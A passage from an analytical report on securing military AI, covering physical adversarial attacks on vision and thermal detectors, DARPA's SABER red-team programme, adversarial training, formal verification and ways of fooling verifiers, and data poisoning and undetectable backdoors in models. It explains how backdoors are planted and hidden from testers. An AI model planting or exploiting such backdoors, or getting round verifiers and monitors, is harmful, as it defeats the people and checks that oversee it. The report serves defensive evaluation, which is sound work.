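The committee's argument depends on conventional security keeping attackers away from the model. The best-known public evidence about that security is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of Pentagon cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Testers routinely found mission-threatening vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development.

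Many of the attacks were simple. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some testers made no effort to hide, and operators still didn't notice them. In one system the warning light for intrusions was always red, so nobody paid attention to it. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Officials in several programmes nevertheless told the GAO that their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

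These results are old, few of the systems would have relied on machine learning, and the results don't show how secure a particular drone is in 2026. They do show that the claim "the network is protected" should be tested like any other. Under the 2026 manual, planners may not leave a component out of a test because they know it will fail, and the test team may not change its plan for that reason.

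A red team that tests a highly connected AI system should probably begin with passwords, suppliers and network connections before moving on to the model, because an intruder who can edit the target list does not need to fool the vision model.

### Physical attacks on cameras and heat sensors

The stop-sign experiment that the National Academies committee cites is still a useful reference point for attacks that bypass the network, because the researchers measured the same attack indoors and on the road. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The model gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen for 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the model when they designed the stickers, but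 needed none to use them.

Later work moved closer to military sensing. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches, placed them on or beside parked cars and photographed the cars from above. The patches significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars. The researchers also studied how such attacks are affected by lighting, weather and distance to the camera, which all matter to anyone trying to hide from a satellite or a high-flying drone.

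Heat sensors are vulnerable too. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) built a handheld board of small light bulbs that lowered a detector's average precision by 34.48% in recorded video. Average precision is a standard score that reflects both how many people a detector finds and how often its detections are right. A blank board of the same size lowered the score by 14.91%, so more than two-fifths of the effect came from covering part of the person. Few reports of success rates are useful without this sort of control, because armies can already hide things by covering them.

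None of these experiments involved a military recognition system, an operator or a second sensor. Evidence from war is more direct but much less precise. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane, The War Zone reported. No public count exists of weapons that missed because of the tyres, and there is no sign that Russia calculated their arrangement against a particular model, as the researchers did with their stickers and patches. The tyres show that cheap camouflage can interfere with machine vision, but not how well an optimised attack would work in combat.

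### SABER's attempt to measure the risk

DARPA set up SABER to fill this gap. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". At the launch in March 2025, Bastian said the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no test ground for them, no adequate tools, and no established tactics for combining physical, cyber and electronic attacks. Bastian was recruiting for a programme to supply these things, and classified work may have gone further than the slides could show.

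Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers have concentrated too much on the model. SABER's red team may therefore attack any of the eight points on the programme's slide, provided the harm comes through the AI. The team may break into a vehicle to change what its vision model perceives, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack.

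The programme has two exercises, each lasting nine months:

- The ground-vehicle exercise uses a robot that drives itself across rough terrain. The red team tries to corrupt the robot's picture of its surroundings so that it plans badly and slows down. Success is a lower average speed.
- The drone exercise uses a small helicopter-type drone on reconnaissance or strike missions, probably with only ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team first disrupts the link to the human pilot, which leaves the AI in charge, and then interferes with what the AI perceives. Success is a mission that fails.

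Each exercise includes four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine, each lasting at least a week. In the first, the team uses only existing techniques, to set a baseline. The team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance, though the organisers will vary how much it knows about the system. DARPA also plans to test how easily defenders notice an attack, and whether poisoned data survive a system's retraining process. The programme does not cover language models.

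SABER's central hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools will do better than one without them. SABER plans to test this by comparing later experiments with the baseline. But by month nine the team will have spent months studying the same vehicle, so it may improve through practice alone. A second team with equal practice and only the old tools would make the comparison fairer. Bastian also expects tactics that work on these two machines to apply to new battlefield systems, because the two differ in sensors, movement and viewpoint. That may be true, but two machines are a small sample.

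### The score, and an error in it

Bastian's slides give a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. A higher R means a more effective team.

Suppose a robot that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 8 km/h under attack, so P = 0.4. Let T = 0.5 and C = 0.3, and let the weights for P, T and C be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.4, so R = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The programme's targets for R are 10% above its baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth, or 2.75, 3.0 and 3.5 if the baseline is 2.5.

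A team can raise R without doing more damage. If it halves both time and cost while the robot still slows to 8 km/h, the sum falls to 0.3 and R rises by a third, to 3.33. Rewarding this is reasonable because attackers care about time and cost. But anyone judging the robot needs to see P, T and C separately, because they can't tell from R alone whether the robot became easier to stop or the team became quicker.

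The drone exercise has a more serious problem. The slide defines the numerator of P as performance under attack, which for a drone would be its mission success rate, but the accompanying table lists the mission failure rate. The example below shows the effect for a drone that normally completes 80% of its missions, with the same T, C and weights as before.

| Result of the attack | P from success rate | R | P from failure rate | R |
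|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect: 80% of missions succeed | 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 3.08 |
| Strong effect: 32% of missions succeed | 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85 | 1.60 |

With the failure rate in the numerator, a useless attack scores almost twice as high as a strong one. This is probably an error in the table, and using the success rate under attack would correct it. The slide also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is easy to misread because 1/R falls as attacks become more harmful, faster or cheaper. A low value therefore means a high risk.

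### Contracts and the wait for results

DARPA awarded the three known contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total, in 2026. Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4,699,075 in February, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* listing. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

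The programme should last 24 months, including four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If it began with the February contracts, that exercise would run until early 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. No results appear to be public yet, and many may never be, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

SABER won't repair the systems it attacks. Its red team will share its findings with the developers, but DARPA has excluded robustness work from the programme. Developers who want to repair the model itself will most likely use adversarial training.

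### Adversarial training and what it costs

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each training picture, an attack program searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that altered picture. In symbols, it replaces the ordinary error on x with the worst error on x + δ under any permitted δ:

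minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ: error of f(x + δ; θ) ]

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training because it repeats the search for δ as the model changes, and it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. An ordinary network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right, but only 3.5% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. After adversarial training, the network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of attacked ones right.

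Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of all pictures come from an attacker, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on the other 1 − q and raises it by 42.3 points on q. These effects balance when 7.9(1 − q) = 42.3q, or q ≈ 0.16. If attackers supply less than about 16% of the pictures, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. But an enemy chooses when to attack, so mistakes under attack may do far more harm. If each does ten times as much harm, the balance point drops to about 2%.

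Results have since improved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on the same pictures with the same limit on changes. They estimated that with larger models and more data, robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, partly because some attacks alter a picture so much that people misread it too. The best accuracy on unaltered pictures from this collection is close to 100%.

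Military developers can't assume these numbers apply to their own systems. The pictures are 32 pixels wide, and changing each colour value by at most 8 steps is very different from putting tyres on a wing or a net over a truck. The National Academies committee complained that such benchmarks were inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that even on benchmarks researchers didn't understand the trade-off between robustness and performance. It recommended that the Air Force measure this trade-off under operational conditions. It also warned that a heavily trained model may reveal, to someone who probes it, which attacks its developers prepared for.

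### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A model trained against one kind of change may be no safer against another. The committee found that defences prepared in advance "are not effective for novel attacks". Similarly, in the Go experiments, KataGo kept losing to new versions of an attack it had practised against.

Researchers have repeatedly made this mistake when testing their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to decide how to change an input, but the inputs that caused failures still existed. Attacks designed to get around the hiding defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

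Researchers who built later defences knew about this problem and tried to test against attackers who adapt. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of these defences and got past all of them. No single method worked on every defence, so they had to study each one and tailor an attack to it. Automated attack tools are therefore useful for a first check, but passing them is little evidence that a defence will withstand a determined opponent.

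A red team that tests a repaired military model should therefore know exactly how the model was repaired and have time to design an attack against that repair. If the developers object that a real enemy wouldn't know these details, the team can report results for attacks made with and without that knowledge. The model might stay in service for years, and an enemy may later learn the details from a leak, a captured drone or patient probing.

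## Proving that a model withstands an attack

A robustness proof covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas even a skilled red team can report only on the attacks it tried. Engineers produce these proofs through formal verification, using a program called a verifier that works from the model's parameters instead of running the model on examples. The weakness of this method is that an enemy can use attacks outside the limit, which the proof doesn't cover.

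### What a robustness proof states

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most a chosen limit ε. For example, x might be one photograph of a launcher, and ε might be two brightness steps out of 255. A proof of local robustness would then show that no combination of changes of up to two steps per pixel can alter the model's answer for that photograph.

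A proof that the attack can't change the model's answer doesn't show that the answer is right. The model may mistake the launcher for a bus with or without the attack. The proof also applies to only one photograph. Researchers therefore run the verifier on a whole test set and calculate the certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and that the attack provably can't make it misclassify.

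A model's true robust accuracy lies between two figures that testers can measure: its certified accuracy and its accuracy under a red team's attacks. Certified accuracy may be too low because a verifier can fail to find a proof for a picture that is safe, while accuracy under attack may be too high because the red team can miss an attack that works.

### A verifier at work on two units

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative value into zero. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLUs, a and b:

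a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − a − b

The model reports a launcher when the score is above zero. The original input is x = 0, which scores 1.5, and an attacker may move x anywhere from −1 to 1. A verifier can check whether the attacker can hide the launcher in three steps:

1. Bound each unit. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1. These bounds allow a score as low as 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the verifier has proved nothing yet.
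2. Split into cases. The bound was too pessimistic, because a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative. The verifier therefore treats positive and negative x separately.
3. Bound again. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and b is at most 1, and the score is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every permitted input, which completes the proof.

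If the score had been 0.8 − a − b, the attacker could have reached −0.2 by setting x to 1. The verifier would then have returned x = 1 as a counterexample, which engineers can run on the real model and use in retraining.

A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one is usually faster but sometimes ends without an answer. In practice there is always a time limit, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

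Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them may have 2^n cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. However, the bounds settle many ReLUs without a split, and in their experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. A larger ε leaves more ReLUs unsettled, and the proof can take much longer. For one input to an aircraft network, it took 6 seconds with an ε of 0.01 and about four hours with an ε of 0.1.

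### Proofs for a collision-avoidance system

That network came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, to select "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side.

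Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every one had gone well, the 3/n rule would still have allowed a failure rate of two in a million. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them. In just under eight hours in total, they proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, under the conditions they specified. Another property was false for the network they checked. After 11 hours, the verifier found an input that produced the wrong turn, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulations. The verifier ran out of time on a third property.

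The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the original verification, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

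### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies ordinary photographs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems that used this network, though some let the attacker change only one pixel. The problem closest to military target recognition used an object detector that processes images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 images that the detector would still find the object. The designers had replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network to make this possible.

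Size is only part of the difficulty, since a network may be robust in a way that is very hard to prove. Developers can use certified training to produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for three networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 is the collection of tiny pictures used in the adversarial-training experiments, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger pictures of 200 kinds of object.

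| Pictures | Permitted change per colour value | Right on unaltered pictures | Proved right under every permitted change | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A buyer might have to choose between the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested by attack and the certified one, both with a limit of 8 steps. The first withstood known attacks on 74% of pictures, while the second is certified to withstand any attack within the limit on 35.5%. The certified network also gets more than four in ten unaltered pictures wrong. For most military uses, a guarantee against such small changes probably does not justify losing so much accuracy.

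### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the size problem by using only the network's outputs. They add different random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer. The network and this vote together form a smoothed model. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against, so a small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly.

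Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p1 be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p2 the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back into z. The distance between the original picture and the altered one is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

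Suppose s = 0.5, and the model classifies 90% of noisy copies as "launcher" and 10% as "truck". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument, which is simplest with two possible answers. When the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all the networks that answer "launcher" for 90% of the original cloud, the one that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's move. Even that network's share of "launcher" votes falls only to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which reaches one half when d is 0.64. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works, so it holds for a network of any size.

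In an ordinary digital image, a distance of 0.64 corresponds to 163 brightness steps out of 255. An attacker could change one colour value by 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and spreading the change evenly over all of them moves each by less than half a step.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified that a smoothed model would classify 49% of test pictures correctly despite any change up to a distance of 0.5. The same model classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a distance of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a model that classified 44% of unaltered pictures correctly.

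The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can calculate p1 and p2 exactly for a real network. The researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds and left a 0.1% chance that the stated distance was too large. In service, a smoothed model can vote with far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays within the guaranteed distance can still push the vote towards a tie and make the model decline much more often. If a drone gives no answer, that may help the crew of a hidden launcher as much as a wrong answer would.

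### A camouflage net is not a small pixel change

Suppose a camouflage net covers 50 × 50 pixels of a greyscale picture and changes each by half the brightness range. This moves the picture a distance of √2,500 × 0.5 = 25, about 39 times the 0.64 in the example. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the net, or the stickers and tyres used in physical attacks.

Raising the limit to 25 wouldn't solve this, because a change of that size could also replace the launcher with a real bus, and then the model's answer should change. The tester needs a limit that allows for nets, paint and mud but rules out swapping in a bus, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula over pixels.

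Researchers have begun to work on proofs that cover more realistic changes. One set of competition problems concerns a camera that moves or turns indoors by tiny amounts, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so the proof covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

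Writing the right property can be hard even for a network with only five inputs. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the property. Writing a property that is too weak is a more dangerous mistake, because the verifier can prove it without giving any warning that it is inadequate.

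Verification can miss a backdoor in a similar way. If the backdoor's trigger is a large marking on a vehicle, adding the marking changes the picture by more than the limit. The verifier could then prove the model robust on every clean test picture even though the backdoor remained.

### Sensors and software outside the proof

The ACAS Xu proofs start from five numbers that describe the two aircraft. If someone causes the sensor that measures distance to give a false reading, the network may give advice that is right for that reading but wrong for the real aircraft. Other software chooses which of the 45 networks to use, based partly on the previous advice. A fault in that software could cause a collision without contradicting any of the proofs.

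A robustness proof helps most with one of the points of attack Bastian lists, the live feed, where an intruder might make small changes to the data. It does not protect against someone replacing the model file, because the proof covers only the old file. Engineers can extend a proof to include what the model controls. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, CORA, that can verify a network together with the motion of the vehicle it steers, such as a car that must keep a safe distance. The result depends on how well the equations of motion describe the real car.

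### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Rounding is a subtler problem, and it affects both verifiers and the networks they check. Computers usually round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the result can depend on the format of the numbers and the order of the steps. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in a common 32-bit format, which can't hold 2^24 + 1 exactly, but comes to 1 in the 64-bit format. Most verifiers treat the network as if it did no rounding. Katz and colleagues reduced the rounding errors in their own verifier but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

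Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker could use these rounding errors. They trained two small networks to resist attack, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each test picture, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove the network robust. They next used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, then added tiny random changes until rounding in the running network altered it.

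The experiment covered 32 pictures from each collection and five standard ways of running the network, 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, the attack produced a picture that fooled the network although the verifier had ruled this out. The method of calculation made a large difference. The method with the largest rounding errors, which programmers use because it is fast, was attacked 64 times and accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

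These pictures were all at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and an enemy could rarely arrange that in the field. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and a forerunner of the 2026 winner, did not certify any of the adjusted digit pictures. But Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN too when they were free to design the network. This attack matters more for defence than the adjusted pictures do, because an armed force may accept a supplier's model on the strength of a proof. Jia and Rinard also warned against the obvious fix of proving robustness for a slightly larger limit than required, because someone who designs the network can magnify the rounding error until it exceeds any such margin.

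A complete verifier may pass its equations to a general-purpose optimisation program, which also rounds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in this program to attack the verifier. The verifier could therefore reach a false conclusion even though its mathematical method was correct. Verifiers that rely only on carefully rounded bounds don't have this weakness.

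Szász and colleagues then found a way to mislead those verifiers too. They built networks that detect the format or order of the calculations from differences in the results, like the sum above that gives 0 in one format and 1 in another, and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network could behave well in the ideal arithmetic of the proof but misclassify most inputs on a particular chip. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. An attacker needs detailed knowledge of the equipment on which the model will run, which a supplier often has.

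### How verification tools have responded

Some verifiers now round every bound outwards, so that their own rounding errors can only make the result more cautious. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it does this correctly on ordinary processors. Jia and Rinard, and later Szász and colleagues, also point to networks that use whole or fixed-point numbers, for which engineers can eliminate or firmly limit rounding errors.

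The competition has become stricter about wrong answers. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers know the answers to some problems in advance, and the designers of others included attacks that they made hard to find. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked as incorrect, and the winner had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

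Scoring still can't catch every false proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, while the overall winner proved 123. The designers had removed the pictures they could find an attack for, and the rules accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks or a bug, and we can't tell which from the scores. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output their proofs, so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step.

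Checkable proofs are becoming more important because verifiers are now much easier to write. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in 2026 with no results marked as incorrect. Its success suggests that a defence ministry could afford a second, independent verifier, which would expose some bugs in the first but not an error that both share, such as ignoring how the deployed chip rounds numbers.

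### When to pay for a proof

A proof is most useful for a small network with a few inputs that have a clear physical meaning, when one failure could be disastrous and the model will stay unchanged for years. Collision avoidance and flight control fit this description. Engineers can state what must never happen, and the proof can cover every input within a realistic range.

Formal verification is poorly suited to a camera-based target recogniser. Developers may retrain the model every few months, and each retraining invalidates the old proofs. For one of the certified CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 1,433 of 10,000 pictures. On a single machine, those failures alone would take more than 16 days. A red team that spent that time testing with nets, paint and a real drone would learn more about what an enemy is likely to do. Red-teaming is also more informative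 whenever the main danger lies in the sensors, the network connections or the operators.

Testers can also combine attacks with proofs. Many verifiers try a quick attack first, because a counterexample rules out a proof. A red team can start with the pictures that the verifier failed to certify, because if the verifier is correct, no attack within the limit can succeed on the certified ones. An official who receives a proof should ask for the exact property proved, the list of inputs it covers, the number of inputs left undecided, and the arithmetic it assumes. If the chip in the fielded drone calculates differently from what the proof assumes, the testers should at least rerun their attacks on that chip.

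## Checking the data, models and software a system is built from

A model with a backdoor can pass both a red team's tests and a robustness proof if nobody shows it the trigger. Engineers therefore also check the training data, any ready-made model they started from, and the software around both. These checks make a backdoor harder to plant and don't require anyone to guess the trigger, though each has gaps.

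### How poisoned examples change a model

An intruder could add pictures of launchers with an orange square on the roof to a training set and label them "truck". Launchers of the same shape appear elsewhere in the set with the label "launcher", so only the square separates the two groups, and the model learns to respond to it. Ordinary pictures contain no orange squares, so the model's accuracy on them hardly changes.

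The intruder can get a similar result with correct labels by adding pictures of real trucks that carry the square, altered so that the truck itself is hard to recognise. The model learns to associate the square with trucks, and later classifies a launcher carrying the square as a truck.

A clean model could give the same answers as this one on every picture without an orange square. A test set with no orange squares would then give both models the same score, whether it contained a hundred pictures or ten million. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because it puts an upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary pictures, and the backdoored model is accurate on those.

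There are far too many possible triggers for testers to try them all. A patch of 5 × 5 black or white pixels has 2^25 patterns, about 34 million, and fits into a 100 × 100 pixel picture in 9,216 positions. Testing every pattern in every position on one picture would take almost ten years at 1,000 tries per second. A 10 × 10 patch has about 10^30 patterns, and a real trigger might be a colour or an arrangement of objects instead.

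The National Academies committee noted that attackers can also hide triggers from people and machines. Because it considered testing every trigger infeasible, it recommended making backdoors hard to plant and building monitors to detect drops in performance during use. Testers can plant a simulated backdoor to check whether the monitor detects it. Such a monitor is suited to attacks that lower overall performance, but could easily miss a backdoor that hides three launchers on one morning.

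### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to express the amount of training data an attacker must control as a percentage. This was reassuring for large language models, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce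 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Some earlier work assumed an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the text, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

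The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. It usually stayed in English after phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would probably have seen nothing odd. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model. The model then complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

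These results undermine the idea that a huge training set dilutes poisoned documents until they are harmless, but they don't show that 250 documents could make a military model hide launchers. The researchers chose gibberish as the output because it is easy to measure during training, and any officer would notice it. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows, and earlier studies reached conflicting results on this. More complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action only in certain situations, may need more documents. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and none was a vision model.

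Planting the documents may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set, or about 0.27% of one typical training set.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An attacker who does the training can hide a backdoor much better than one who only adds documents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a buyer who hires a dishonest company to train a model. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every tester T with a feasible amount of computing time,

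| Pr[T accepts the clean model] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model] |

is negligibly small. With unlimited time a tester might still succeed.

Their simplest construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers normally. To find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, as much of internet security already does. The proof covers testers who can query the model but not read its parameters, where they might find the signature checker.

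A second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It works for models that pass their input through a layer of randomly chosen functions and train only what follows. The company picks the "random" numbers for that layer so that they secretly favour one direction. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem, continuous learning with errors, that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The researchers gave a similar construction, under a different assumption, for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They did not prove undetectability for the deep networks that recognise targets.

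These backdoors also limit what verifiers can do. The company can make a model that seems robust, even though anyone with the secret key can change its answer by slightly altering any input. A correct verifier would never certify that model. But if the verifier can't distinguish it from an honestly trained model, it can't certify the honestly trained model in a feasible time either.

Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. For example, a model that should multiply by three might have a backdoor that makes it answer 0 when the input is 5. A user who wants the answer for 5 picks a random number, say 7, adds it to 5, and asks about 12 and 7 instead. The model answers 36 and 21, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 15. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this method gives a wrong result at most about 2% of the time, and repeating it with other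 random numbers lowers the risk further.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody knows a comparable rule for deducing what is in one photograph from the model's answers about others. The 2022 paper also describes a defence, related to randomized smoothing, that adds noise when the model is in use. It only protects against triggers that change the input slightly, and a painted square changes it too much.

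Testing cannot fully protect the buyer of a target recogniser from a dishonest trainer. The buyer therefore has to control who trains the model, what data they use and, if possible, who supplies the random numbers used in training.

### Six checks, from raw data to retraining

Checking begins with a record of where each item of data came from, who labelled it and how it was changed afterwards. If a contractor or website later turns out to be compromised, engineers can find and remove everything it supplied. They can also reject pictures of unknown origin. But the record doesn't show whether a picture is misleading. If an opponent places decoys under a drone's flight path, the record of which drone took the pictures and when will still be accurate. Blake, who works for a security company, recommends in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*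 also checking the format and values of data wherever they enter a system. This is sensible for catching corrupt files, but it can miss a poisoned picture because the file's format and values can be normal.

Developers can protect a finished model with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one parameter gives a completely different hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the equipment in the field recalculates the hash and checks the signature before loading the model. This detects whether anyone has swapped or edited the model after signing. It doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when it was signed, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any model they like.

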